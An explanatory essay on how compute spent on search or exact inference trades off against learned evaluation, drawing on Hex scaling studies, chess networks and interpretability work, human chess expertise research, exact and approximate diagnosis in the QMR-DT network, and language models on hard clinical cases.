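In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose it because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. He used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, which took about 500 hours on graphics processors. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing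 them against each other, with 1,024 games per pairing. The best snapshots also played MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9 and whose rating Jones set to zero.

Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. The compute needed to reach perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, so it also grew exponentially with side length. From 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, that growth multiplies the compute by about 118,000, while the number of ways to fill the board with black stones, white stones and gaps grows by a factor of about 2 × 10³⁴. Jones's results cover only seven board sizes, so they don't show whether the sevenfold rate continues on larger boards.

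Jones took snapshots of networks trained on the 9 by 9 board and varied the search during play from 1 to 512 positions per move. For a fixed rating, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. This continued until the search was down to one position per move, which is a single pass of the network.

Suppose a program needs 225 units of compute per move to reach a certain strength. With ten times the training it needs 15 units, and with a hundred times the training it needs 1. In this example, each tenfold increase in training divides the compute per move by 15, so a hundredfold increase divides it by 15², or 225.

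The second tenfold increase in training is much less efficient than the first. Going from 1 to 10 times the original training adds 9 times the original compute and saves 210 units of search per move. Going from 10 to 100 times adds 90 times the original compute and saves only 14 more units, so each unit saved takes 150 times as much training. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the program will play. If the original training used as much compute as a million moves of the original search, the hundredfold increase saves as much compute as it added after about 99 million moves.

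Jones was surprised that the two kinds of compute could replace each other so easily, because he had expected compute during play to be worth far less than the same amount of compute in training. He suggests that this happens because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that may come up.

Jones also noticed that a player trained with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games, which matches a simple lottery. If one player draws two random numbers, the other draws one, and the highest number wins, the player with two draws wins two-thirds of the time. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until other games show it too. It is also only approximate, because the lottery gives 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in draws, while he measured 500 per tenfold increase in compute.

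*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proved the general form of the lottery result for AI agents that make repeated attempts at a task. If one agent keeps the best of n independent attempts and another keeps the best of m, every attempt is equally likely to be the best overall. The odds in favor of the first agent are therefore n to m, a lead of 400 × log₁₀(n/m) Elo points.

They used this as a yardstick for four agents built on language models, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The agents worked on fourteen open-ended programming and research problems with up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text a language model reads and writes. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but by the largest budgets all four were gaining fewer than 400, so additional tokens would have been better used to start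 afresh than to continue. On one packing problem, three parallel sessions beat a single long session by 264 points on the same total budget.

The experiment kept the trained models fixed and varied only the compute the agents used while working on a task. It measures the return on that compute but not the return on training compute, which an exchange rate like Jones's also requires.

### Chess without search

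Ruoss and colleagues replaced search entirely with a learned evaluation. They trained it on ratings of every legal move in 530 million positions from ten million human games on Lichess. Stockfish produced the ratings, taking 50 milliseconds per move, for a total of 8,864 days of computing.

The network with 270 million parameters reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It couldn't have relied on memory alone, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

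Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that human and program ratings may be on different scales, that humans resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs are better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes. In their tournament, Stockfish scored 2711 with the same 50 milliseconds per move that it had used to label the data. The network had gained much of Stockfish's strength from those labels but was still about 400 points weaker.

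"Without search" also needs qualification. The network runs once for every legal move, so the program compares all the positions one step ahead. The program uses Stockfish in some clearly won positions, because the network often gives several winning moves the same top score and, with no memory of its earlier moves, can switch between plans without finishing the game. When the five best moves all score above 99%, the program checks them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation agrees, plays the one Stockfish chooses.

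CF-240M chooses each move from a single pass, playing the one with the highest policy probability. It reached a rating of 2347, slightly above the network of Ruoss and colleagues, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. It learned from 500 million games that an earlier network had played with a search of 600 positions per move. At roughly 200 positions per game, those searches add up to about 60 trillion evaluations.

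In both projects, the search took place before the first game. The computation is spread over every game the networks play afterwards, and the networks can apply what they learned to new positions if those positions resemble the old ones.

### Where play without search fails

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a chess network on positions unlike those in its training data. They trained the network, which has about 270 million parameters, to imitate Stockfish's best moves, but left out certain unusual positions, such as those with three white queens. They then checked whether its moves were legal and whether they matched Stockfish's first choice.

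| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start of a game | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions, with the back row shuffled | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| White has 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned the rules of piece movement well enough to apply them to boards it had never seen, but its ability to choose good moves carried over less well. The drop in the last column overstates the problem somewhat, because an opening position has many good moves and the network can choose one that Stockfish ranks second or third. Its choice was among Stockfish's top ten moves 88.8% of the time in the Chess960 starting positions, but only 13.8% of the time in the positions with extra knights and rooks.

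The results were clearer in full games, where Mészáros and colleagues played the network against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The network finished 115 points above the level 2 version in standard chess, but 124 points below it in Chess960. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network came last, behind five weakened versions of an engine adapted to that game. Explicit search works better from a new starting position because it works out the consequences of the rules each time.

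The network was about as strong in Chess960 (rated 1571) as in standard chess (1550) against the mix of people and programs on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues think this is because humans also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides. The network is much weaker than Ruoss and colleagues' network, and a stronger one might adapt better.

Even within a familiar game, learned networks are weaker on rare positions. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) compared AlphaZero-style networks with an exact alpha-beta solver for Connect Four. The networks were most accurate on the positions that came up most often. These were mostly early positions, which also took the solver the longest because they have many possible continuations. As positions became rarer, the solver's time fell exponentially while the networks' errors grew.

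A learned evaluation therefore saved the most work where search needed the most computation, and it was least reliable where search needed little. This is a good reason to combine the two. However, Neumann and Gros also found that larger networks played worse beyond a certain size in checkers and the African game Oware. Many games of each converge on the same few endings, which makes late positions common in the training data. The larger networks had become better at these endings and worse at the more important early positions.

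### Does the network look ahead internally?

A network could in principle do a small search within its layers, with each layer working out the consequences of what earlier layers found. Ruoss and colleagues tested networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, but fell back to 79.5% with thirty-two. Lookahead within the layers could explain this result, but extra layers could also help in other ways.

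Any search inside the network must also be small. The network does the same amount of arithmetic for every position, no matter how many lines of play follow from it, so it cannot search them all deeply.

Lin and colleagues examined the internals of Leela's BT4 network. For each of the network's two highest-rated moves, they identified the 100 components that most influenced its probability. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. The network therefore seems to assess its candidate moves side by side, through largely separate calculations. A tree search would also follow the opponent's replies to each move.

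Lin and colleagues' analysis of the missed mate in one shows that these calculations can include irrelevant features of a position as well as relevant ones. The queen's capture on h7 is mate because Black's rook does not defend that square. When they altered the component that tracks the rook's defence so that h7 appeared to be protected, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, so the network was clearly using this fact. It undervalued the mate because of an irrelevant white pawn on g2. When they switched off the component that registered this pawn, the probability rose to 90.6%.

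In another position, Lin and colleagues also found a form of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had reported in 2024 in particular parts of an earlier Leela network. They traced a longer chain of computation behind it. Because they studied only one architecture and selected positions, their work does not show how often the network looks ahead or how many moves its lookahead can cover.

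## How do human masters judge a position with so little search?

A chess grandmaster choosing a move considers a few dozen possibilities, while an engine can check millions of positions every second. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot wanted to know whether masters look further ahead than weaker players. Between 1938 and 1943 he showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. His subjects included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, de Groot (1978) compared five grandmasters with five experts (strong players just below master level) on the same position.

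| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Longest line calculated, counting both sides' moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned in total | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Quality of the chosen move (higher is better) | 8.2 | 5.2 |

De Groot's five grandmasters and five experts searched to almost the same depth and mentioned about as many moves. But four of the grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, and all five experts missed their chance to win. De Groot concluded that the grandmasters' lines were more relevant because they had judged the position before they began to calculate. For comparison, a full search seven moves deep covers about 64 billion lines at 35 legal moves per position.

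If stronger players take in more of a position at a glance, the difference should show within seconds. De Groot showed four players of different strengths a series of positions for a few seconds each, and after each one asked where the pieces stood. In fourteen trials, Euwe scored 93% of the available points, as did de Groot himself, who played at about master level. An expert scored 68% and a weaker club player 51%.

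After seeing a position with 22 pieces for five seconds, Euwe named the square of every piece and had begun to evaluate it. He had noticed White's strong attack on Black's hemmed-in king, asked himself how much extra material Black had in return, and counted two pieces. By the time he reported this, he believed Black was winning. The expert placed 17 pieces correctly but thought material was equal.

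### Real and scrambled positions

Chess masters do not seem to have better memories in general, but they remember positions from real games better than weaker players do. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) had a master, a strong amateur and a beginner each look at a board for five seconds and then rebuild it on a second board. Some positions came from real games, and others had the same pieces scattered at random. In real middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about sixteen correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. In the random positions, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner did with real positions.

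According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, pooling many such experiments shows that experts have a small but robust advantage even on random boards. This is probably because a few familiar groups of pieces survive the scrambling by chance.

Chase and Simon called such a group a chunk, meaning several pieces that a player stores and recalls as one unit. Short-term memory holds only about seven units, so someone who remembers twenty pieces must be grouping them. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon filmed the players and treated any pause of more than two seconds between placing one piece and the next as a boundary. Pieces placed in quick succession usually defended each other, stood side by side or were of the same type. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled-king positions or clusters of pieces of one colour.

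The master's first chunk in a middlegame position averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. Contrary to the theory, he also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per position against 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organise chunks into larger structures, or fill gaps from his knowledge of typical positions. Later work favoured larger structures. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated the experiment, found that masters recalled much bigger chunks, and explained these by templates, large patterns that a master stores whole.

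The usual estimate is that a master knows 50,000 chunks. Gobet, in *Chunks*, traces this figure to Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin, who simulated recall on a computer and extrapolated to a master's performance. Nobody has counted the chunks directly. Chase and Simon suggested a "modest vocabulary" of variations on about half a dozen types of configuration. Even 50,000 is tiny compared with the 10⁴³ positions in Shannon's dictionary.

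### Putting the judgment into words

A person could in principle write down a store of 50,000 patterns. In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) give an example of the advice a pattern can trigger: if there is an open file, consider moving a rook onto it. At five minutes per rule, the whole set would take one person about two years of full-time work.

Such a list would still not reproduce the master's judgment. It would identify moves that deserve attention, but most positions contain many patterns at once, and the list would not include a way to weigh them against each other. The estimate of 50,000 also comes from simulating what masters remember, and nobody knows how many patterns it takes to evaluate a position as they do.

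Masters may be unable to explain fully how they judge a position. Chase and Simon thought that years of practice turn slow, conscious deduction into fast perception, which players probably cannot observe in themselves. De Groot's subjects talked fluently about the moves they were considering, but he called the system by which a master classifies positions "largely implicit". Although he mentioned a library in The Hague with about 10,000 items on chess in 41 languages, he distinguished such encyclopedic knowledge from the experience that he considered the core of mastership.

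An experiment with AlphaZero suggests that players can learn a new way of judging positions without anyone stating it as a rule. AlphaZero trained without human games, so some of what it learned may be absent from human theory. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the network for such knowledge. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, a list of numbers that separates positions where the concept applies from those where it does not. They kept concepts that were uncommon in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

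Four top grandmasters then studied the concepts. A person can't learn a concept by reading a list of numbers, so the grandmasters worked from prototype positions that strongly illustrate each one. They first looked for the best moves on their own, then studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

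Schut and colleagues conclude that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is new to humans but that humans can learn it. They tested only four grandmasters, too few to show how large the effect is, and part of the gain may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples and could use them afterwards, but this did not produce a procedure for checking whether a concept had been applied correctly.

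### Recognition or calculation

Chase and Simon believed that recognition explains most of a master's skill, because familiar patterns suggest good moves, so the master has only a few to check. The psychologist Dennis Holding disagreed and attributed skill to search, general knowledge and evaluation. Researchers have often tested the two views by studying fast games, assuming that time pressure hurts calculation more than recognition.

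In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon studied matches in which world champion Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once. His results were roughly 100 Elo points below his normal level, which they considered a slight loss that showed the power of recognition. A drop that size would have moved him from first in the world to about tenth at the time. After adding more matches, Gobet reported a median performance of 2682 in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, with the middle half of the results spread over about 200 points.

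Blitz chess, with five minutes per player for the whole game, offers a larger sample. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared blitz results with overall ratings in three sets of tournaments. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variance in rating, a correlation of about 0.9, although players had less than 5% of the usual time. In reply, *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) examined games on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. Ratings predicted the winner less well as time limits shortened, which suggests that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

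Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst instead used a computer to count blunders by the same grandmasters in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and in rapid games, with less than thirty seconds. The rate rose from 5.02 to 6.85 blunders per thousand moves, which they called a substantial increase. Gobet replied that cutting the time sixfold had raised the number of blunders by only 36.5%, and that players who relied on search should have blundered more often than that.

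Cutting most of the thinking time reduces search depth less than this reply implies, just as faster hardware adds little depth. At 35 moves per position, a full search with a sixth of the time is shallower by log 6 / log 35, or about half a move by one side. For a player who considers only three moves at each step, the loss is about 1.6 such moves. A small drop in quality is therefore compatible with either theory, and the same problem affects the evidence from Kasparov's matches and from blitz.

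Studies that measure search directly and include weaker players have consistently found that stronger players search more. De Groot may have found no difference in depth because his weaker group was already very strong, about 600 Elo points above the average player according to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*. The difficulty of the position also matters. When Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet used very complex positions, they found that stronger players searched deeper and considered more positions, sometimes ten times as many as in earlier studies.

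A replication of de Groot's experiment, *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), tested 22 players on two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the two weaker groups, but the results otherwise supported de Groot's conclusions. In another study, players thought for five minutes and reported their first idea and their final choice. *Intuition in chess* notes that the stronger players' first ideas were already better, and that in complex positions players of all levels improved their choice by thinking longer.

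Chess is hard to model in enough detail to measure how far ahead a particular person looks. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, therefore used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. Their model evaluates a position by counting features such as three pieces in a row, then searches the most promising continuations. It sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves to estimate how deeply that person searched, how often they overlooked something, and how good their quick evaluation was.

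Thirty people played against the computer over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points, with a margin of error of 26. Deeper planning accounted for 36 points of the gain and fewer oversights for 46. Their evaluation got slightly worse, which reduced the gain by about 7 points. Estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or roughly one move over the experiment. Among 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app who had played at least 100 games, depth also increased and oversights became rarer, but evaluation improved too. The app users had started with worse evaluation than the people in the laboratory, who may have had little left to learn.

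The experiment shows that people plan deeper as they improve, but it probably understates what recognition contributes to chess. The participants were beginners at a game with few features to learn, while a chess master has had years to accumulate patterns. The 46 points from fewer oversights also look more like better recognition than better calculation. The depth estimates depend on the model, too. When players had more time per move, their estimated depth increased but their results did not improve, a mismatch explained in the model by more frequent oversights.

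Even the players who searched most explored very little of the game tree. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the average player in van Opheusden and colleagues' data corresponds to a model that expands its search tree 636 times per move and reaches a depth of about five.

Gobet's computer model of chess expertise, SEARCH, shows how recognising patterns can help a player look further ahead. Familiar patterns suggest moves at every step of a calculation, so the player can follow a line deeper without examining the alternatives. Patterns can also let the player evaluate a position well enough to stop early. In simulations the deepening effect was stronger, and average depth rose with skill. At roughly grandmaster level, with 150,000 chunks (stored patterns), 85% of the moves the model considered came from patterns and 15% from general rules of thumb.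 A complete transcript of a master's calculation can therefore omit most of the reasons for the verdict, because the master used patterns to choose which lines to examine and to judge the positions at the end of them.

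## What does it cost to diagnose by enumerating diseases and evidence?

Doctors have written down much of what they know. By 1989, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a University of Pittsburgh program that took more than twenty person-years to build, covered over 600 diseases and 4,000 findings (symptoms, signs and test results). It recorded how often patients with each disease show each finding. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) turned an earlier version with 534 diseases into a probability model, QMR-DT. They estimated that a machine performing 100 billion multiplications per second would need over 10¹⁴⁴ years to diagnose one patient by calculating directly from this model.

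### Two diseases and one test

QMR-DT is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which points stand for uncertain facts and arrows show which facts influence others. Its arrows run from diseases to findings, and each has a probability.

Shwe and colleagues give an example with two diseases, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) and cancer of the right colon. Either can cause hidden blood in the stool, which a guaiac test detects. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 2% of patients have diverticulitis and 1% have the cancer, independently. Diverticulitis triggers a positive test with probability 0.5 and cancer with probability 0.8. Other causes trigger one with probability 0.02.

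QMR-DT combines causes by a rule called the noisy-OR. The test is negative only if every cause that is present fails to trigger it, and the causes fail independently. In a patient with both diseases, the probability of a negative test is therefore 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.098, and the probability of a positive one is 0.902. There are four possible patients:

| Diverticulitis | Cancer | Probability before the test | Probability of a positive test | Product |
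|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.9702 | 0.020 | 0.01940 |
| yes | no | 0.0198 | 0.510 | 0.01010 |
| no | yes | 0.0098 | 0.804 | 0.00788 |
| yes | yes | 0.0002 | 0.902 | 0.00018 |

The products add up to 0.03756, the overall probability of a positive test. The two rows with cancer contribute 0.00806 of that, so a positive test raises the probability of cancer from 1% to 21.5%.

Now suppose another examination confirms diverticulitis. Only the second and fourth rows remain possible, and the probability of cancer falls by a factor of twelve, to 0.00018 / 0.01028, or 1.8%. The new evidence concerned only diverticulitis, but it made cancer less likely because diverticulitis explains away the positive test.

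The calculation grows so quickly because of explaining away. How strongly a finding points to one disease depends on which other diseases are present, so the direct method goes through every combination of diseases. Three diseases have eight combinations, and n diseases have 2ⁿ. With 534 diseases there are about 6 × 10¹⁶⁰ combinations, and with 600 there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

### Two cheap shortcuts

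The calculation becomes easy if the program assumes that every patient has exactly one disease. It then needs only one row per disease, so checking 534 diseases against 30 findings takes about 16,000 steps. Another shortcut allows several diseases but assesses each one separately, as if the others could not account for the same findings.

*Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 1993) compared both shortcuts with the full noisy-OR model on 20 difficult published cases. The patients had between 18 and 51 positive findings, and autopsies had established their diagnoses. Each shortcut took less than a second per case. Heckerman and Shwe knew of no feasible exact method for the full model, so they estimated its answers by random sampling, which took up to three hours per case on a Macintosh.

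In a case with 51 positive findings and four confirmed diseases, the full model gave five diseases a probability above 50%. The method that assessed diseases separately put 43 of the 50 leading candidates above 50%, because in that method one disease can't make another less likely. The single-disease method put none above 50%, because its probabilities must add up to 100%.

Overall, the full model agreed best with the confirmed diagnoses, but it still ranked the true disease 74th, 116th and 212th in three cases. One possible reason is that autopsy shows what the patient had, which may not be the most probable diagnosis given the earlier findings. Shwe and colleagues also point out that the model treats diseases as independent, although a narrowed aortic valve makes heart failure much more likely. It also treats a history of smoking as an effect of a heart attack. Computing the sum more accurately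 would not correct either error.

### Heckerman's Quickscore

In 1989, Heckerman, in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, gave an exact method called Quickscore that avoids listing combinations of diseases. It starts from the fact that negative findings are cheap. In the example, the probability of a negative test is a sum over four kinds of patient, but the same number comes from multiplying one bracket per disease:

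0.98 × (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98) × (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) = 0.96244

Each bracket covers the two ways a disease can leave the test negative: the patient has the disease but it fails to trigger the test, or the patient does not have it. Multiplying out the brackets gives back the four rows. With 600 diseases, 600 brackets replace 2⁶⁰⁰ rows. If several findings are negative, each bracket includes the probability that the disease, if present, causes none of them.

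A positive finding has no such product, so Quickscore gets it by subtraction. In the example, 1 − 0.96244 = 0.03756, the total from the table. For two positive findings A and B, the calculation is:

P(A and B positive) = 1 − P(A negative) − P(B negative) + P(A and B negative)

The last term is there because the two subtractions both remove the patients in whom A and B are negative. Three positive findings need eight terms, and in general there is one term for every subset S of the positive findings:

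P(findings) = Σ over S of (−1)^|S| × Π over diseases i of [πᵢ × Π over f of (1 − pᵢf) + (1 − πᵢ)]

Here πᵢ is the probability of disease i before any evidence, pᵢf is the probability that disease i causes finding f, and f runs over the findings in S and all the negative findings. To get the probability of one disease, the program repeats the calculation with that disease's π set to 1, multiplies the result by the original π, and divides by the first sum.

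With n diseases, m⁻ negative findings and m⁺ positive findings, the number of steps is proportional to n × m⁻ × 2^(m⁺). It now grows exponentially with the number of positive findings instead of the number of diseases. The table assumes 600 diseases, 20 negative findings and a billion steps per second.

| Positive findings | Terms in the sum | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 0.01 seconds |
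| 20 | about 1 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 13 seconds |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 5 months |

A program can avoid part of this computation by updating the disease probabilities for the negative findings once, before it starts on the positive ones. That removes most of the factor of 20, but the computation still doubles with each positive finding.

On a Macintosh II, Quickscore typically handled nine positive findings in under a minute. It finished a quarter of the 400 cases in QMR's test library within 15 minutes each. Heckerman found that its answers became unreliable beyond about 15 positive findings. Quickscore adds and subtracts terms of around 1 to reach a result that can be smaller than 10⁻¹⁹, and the computer kept only about 19 decimal places. More precise arithmetic would fix this but slow each step.

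Quickscore also depends on the simple form of QMR-DT. Heckerman could not easily extend it to diseases that cause one another or vary in severity, so correcting the model's errors would mean losing the shortcut. General exact methods work on any network, but their running time grows exponentially with treewidth, a measure of how tangled the network is. Shwe and colleagues say exact calculation is practical for MUNIN, a model of nerve disorders with over 1,000 nodes but only about 2,500 links, compared with 40,740 links in QMR-DT.

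### Replacing the sum with an approximation

The cases that doctors find most instructive have far too many positive findings for Quickscore. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 1999) used 48 cases from clinicopathological conferences, where an expert reasons aloud about a difficult patient before hearing the diagnosis. The cases had a median of 36 positive findings and a maximum of 61, and only four had 20 or fewer.

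Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years per case. Doubling their timings for the four small cases with each extra finding suggests about six weeks for the median case and nearly four million years for the largest. The average over all 48 cases should therefore be much higher than 50 years, but either average is too long for a doctor to wait.

The approximation gives positive findings the same product form as negative ones. Under the noisy-OR rule, the probability that a finding is negative is e⁻ˣ, where x is a sum with one number for each disease present, plus a constant for other causes. An exponential of a sum splits into a product with one factor per disease, so negative findings take little compute. The probability of a positive finding is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which does not split. But its logarithm is a curve that always bends downwards, so any tangent line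 lies on or above it. Replacing the curve with a tangent line gives an upper bound on the probability, and this bound does split.

The program adjusts the slope of each line to make the overall limit as tight as possible. It then restores the exact formula for the few findings where the line loosens the limit most, and runs Quickscore on those alone. A related method gives lower limits.

In the four small cases, Quickscore took an average of 26.9 seconds on a fast workstation of the time. The approximation took 0.11 seconds with eight findings treated exactly and 0.85 seconds with twelve. With eight, the twenty most probable diseases all appeared, on average, within the first 23 on the approximate list.

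Checking the other 44 cases was harder because nobody could compute the right answers. Jaakkola and Jordan made two long sampling runs of 400,000 simulated patients per case, but the runs often disagreed, so they kept only the 24 of the 48 cases in which both runs fell roughly within the limits given by their approximation. In those cases, the 20 most probable diseases were among the first 30 on the approximation's list. With a shorter sampling run, they were spread over the first 70, even though the run took about thirty times as much computing time. Keeping only these 24 cases probably favours the approximation, since it removed the cases in which sampling contradicted the approximation's limits.

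The method can also give a guaranteed range for the probability of each disease. Across all 48 cases, the range was tight for about a third of the diseases and too wide to be useful for nearly half. Many ranges were wide partly because Quickscore lost precision, which prevented Jaakkola and Jordan from treating more findings exactly.

### How hard the problem is in general

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof builds a network that evaluates a logical formula. Each variable in the formula becomes a coin toss, and other nodes compute whether the formula is true. The probability of "true" is above zero exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies the formula, so even deciding whether a probability is above zero is NP-hard.

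The exact probability equals the number of satisfying settings divided by 2ⁿ, so a program that could compute it could also count those settings. Exact inference is therefore #P-hard, as Dan Roth showed in a 1996 paper.

Exact inference is hard in QMR-DT even though its network has only two layers, diseases and findings. Suppose each of the n diseases is independently present with probability one half, and each finding has exactly two possible causes, either of which always produces it. All the findings are then positive exactly when at least one cause of each is present. Multiplying the probability of this event by 2ⁿ gives the number of disease sets that contain a cause of every finding, and counting those sets is #P-complete.

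Approximation has hardness results of its own, which depend on the kind of error allowed:

- Roth's result concerns the ratio between the estimate and the true probability. For any fixed ε above zero, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within a factor of 2^(n^(1−ε)) in a network with n points.
- Paul Dagum and Michael Luby's 1993 result concerns the difference between the two, for the probability of an event given observed evidence. It is NP-hard to guarantee an error below one half. A program that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than one half, so the theorem rules out any guarantee better than that. Allowing the program to use random numbers does not help unless NP problems have fast randomised solutions, which theorists doubt.

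Dagum and Luby's theorem depends on there being evidence. Without evidence, a program can estimate the probability of an event by simulating patients at random and counting how often it occurs. About 18,500 simulated patients are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many diseases the network contains. With evidence, a simple simulation has to discard every patient who does not match it. If the observed findings have a probability of 10⁻¹⁹, as in Heckerman's larger cases, the first match takes around 10¹⁹ attempts. The samplers used on QMR-DT reduce this waste by weighting simulated patients, but they are not guaranteed to converge in reasonable time.

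All three results describe the worst case over networks of growing size, so, like the theorems about n by n chess, they give no lower bound for one fixed network such as QMR-DT. Jaakkola and Jordan warn that exact and approximate inference are not necessarily equally hard in practice just because both are NP-hard. In fluid mechanics, for instance, engineers routinely get good approximate solutions to problems that nobody can solve exactly.

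### What a trained classifier avoids and gives up

Simulating a patient is easy, even though inferring diseases from findings is hard. A program can draw a set of diseases from their starting probabilities and then draw the findings they cause, which takes at most about 40,000 steps per patient in QMR-DT. A neural network trained on millions of simulated patients to predict the diseases from the findings learns to approximate the sum. It diagnoses a new patient in a single pass, whether there are 10 positive findings or 60. A network trained on real records does the same without anyone writing down a model first.

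The network never computes the sum, so its answers have no guaranteed range. Its errors are likely to be largest where examples are scarce. The rarest disease in QMR-DT is ectopic ACTH syndrome, with a starting probability of 2 in 100,000, so a million simulated patients would include about 20 who have it. On average, fewer than one of them would also have diabetes, which has a starting probability of 2%.

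A classifier also predicts only what it was trained to predict. A single Bayesian network can give the probability of a disease, of the next test being positive, or of one disease once another has been ruled out. A hospital can update the network for an epidemic by changing one starting probability, whereas a classifier would usually need retraining or a separate correction.

Making the reasoning explicit is a more limited advantage. A doctor who disputes a QMR-DT diagnosis can look up how strongly the model links a disease to a finding and argue about that number. But with 20 positive findings, the calculation has about a million terms, half of them negative, and no doctor could follow it from start to finish.

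### Language models on hard cases

In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) tested language models on clinicopathological conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the same kind of case that Quickscore could not handle. To test diagnosis, they used 377 cases from January 2015 to February 2025. A model read the initial description of each case and listed up to ten possible diagnoses. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether the list included the correct one, and its judgments matched those of physicians 86% of the time.

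They also revealed the cases step by step. After the first event in a patient's history, OpenAI's o3 model had the correct diagnosis on its list in 27% of cases. By the fifth event its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points. Leaving out normal results that a doctor had specifically looked for lowered the accuracy of the first choice by about 2 to 3% across models.

Buckley and colleagues then built a system called Dr. CaBot around o3. It retrieves two similar past cases as examples of style and makes up to 25 searches of 1.6 million medical abstracts before writing its discussion. Across all text tasks, CaBot answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 76% for o3 alone. Those tasks include multiple-choice questions and finding citations as well as diagnosis, so 81% is not its rate of correct diagnoses. Some of the published cases may also have been in the models' training data,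 although results on newer cases were similar.

A test on unpublished cases reduces that worry. Buckley and colleagues gave a version of CaBot based on GPT-5.4 the referral letters of 72 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people who remain undiagnosed after extensive testing. CaBot named the right broad category in 69.4% of cases and ranked the right diagnosis first in 48.6%. But the programme's own evaluation had established a diagnosis for only 26 of these patients. For the other 46, CaBot's answers were compared with the leading hypothesis from a review of their records. In a subset of 26 cases whose letters did not already mention the diagnosis, the figures were 38.5% and 23.1%.

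*Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* reports much lower rates for two other models, 13.3% and 10.0% of 90 cases, compared with 5.6% for clinical review. Only the better model's advantage was statistically significant. The two studies used different models and cases, so their results are not directly comparable, but in both, most of the hardest patients did not get a correct first diagnosis.

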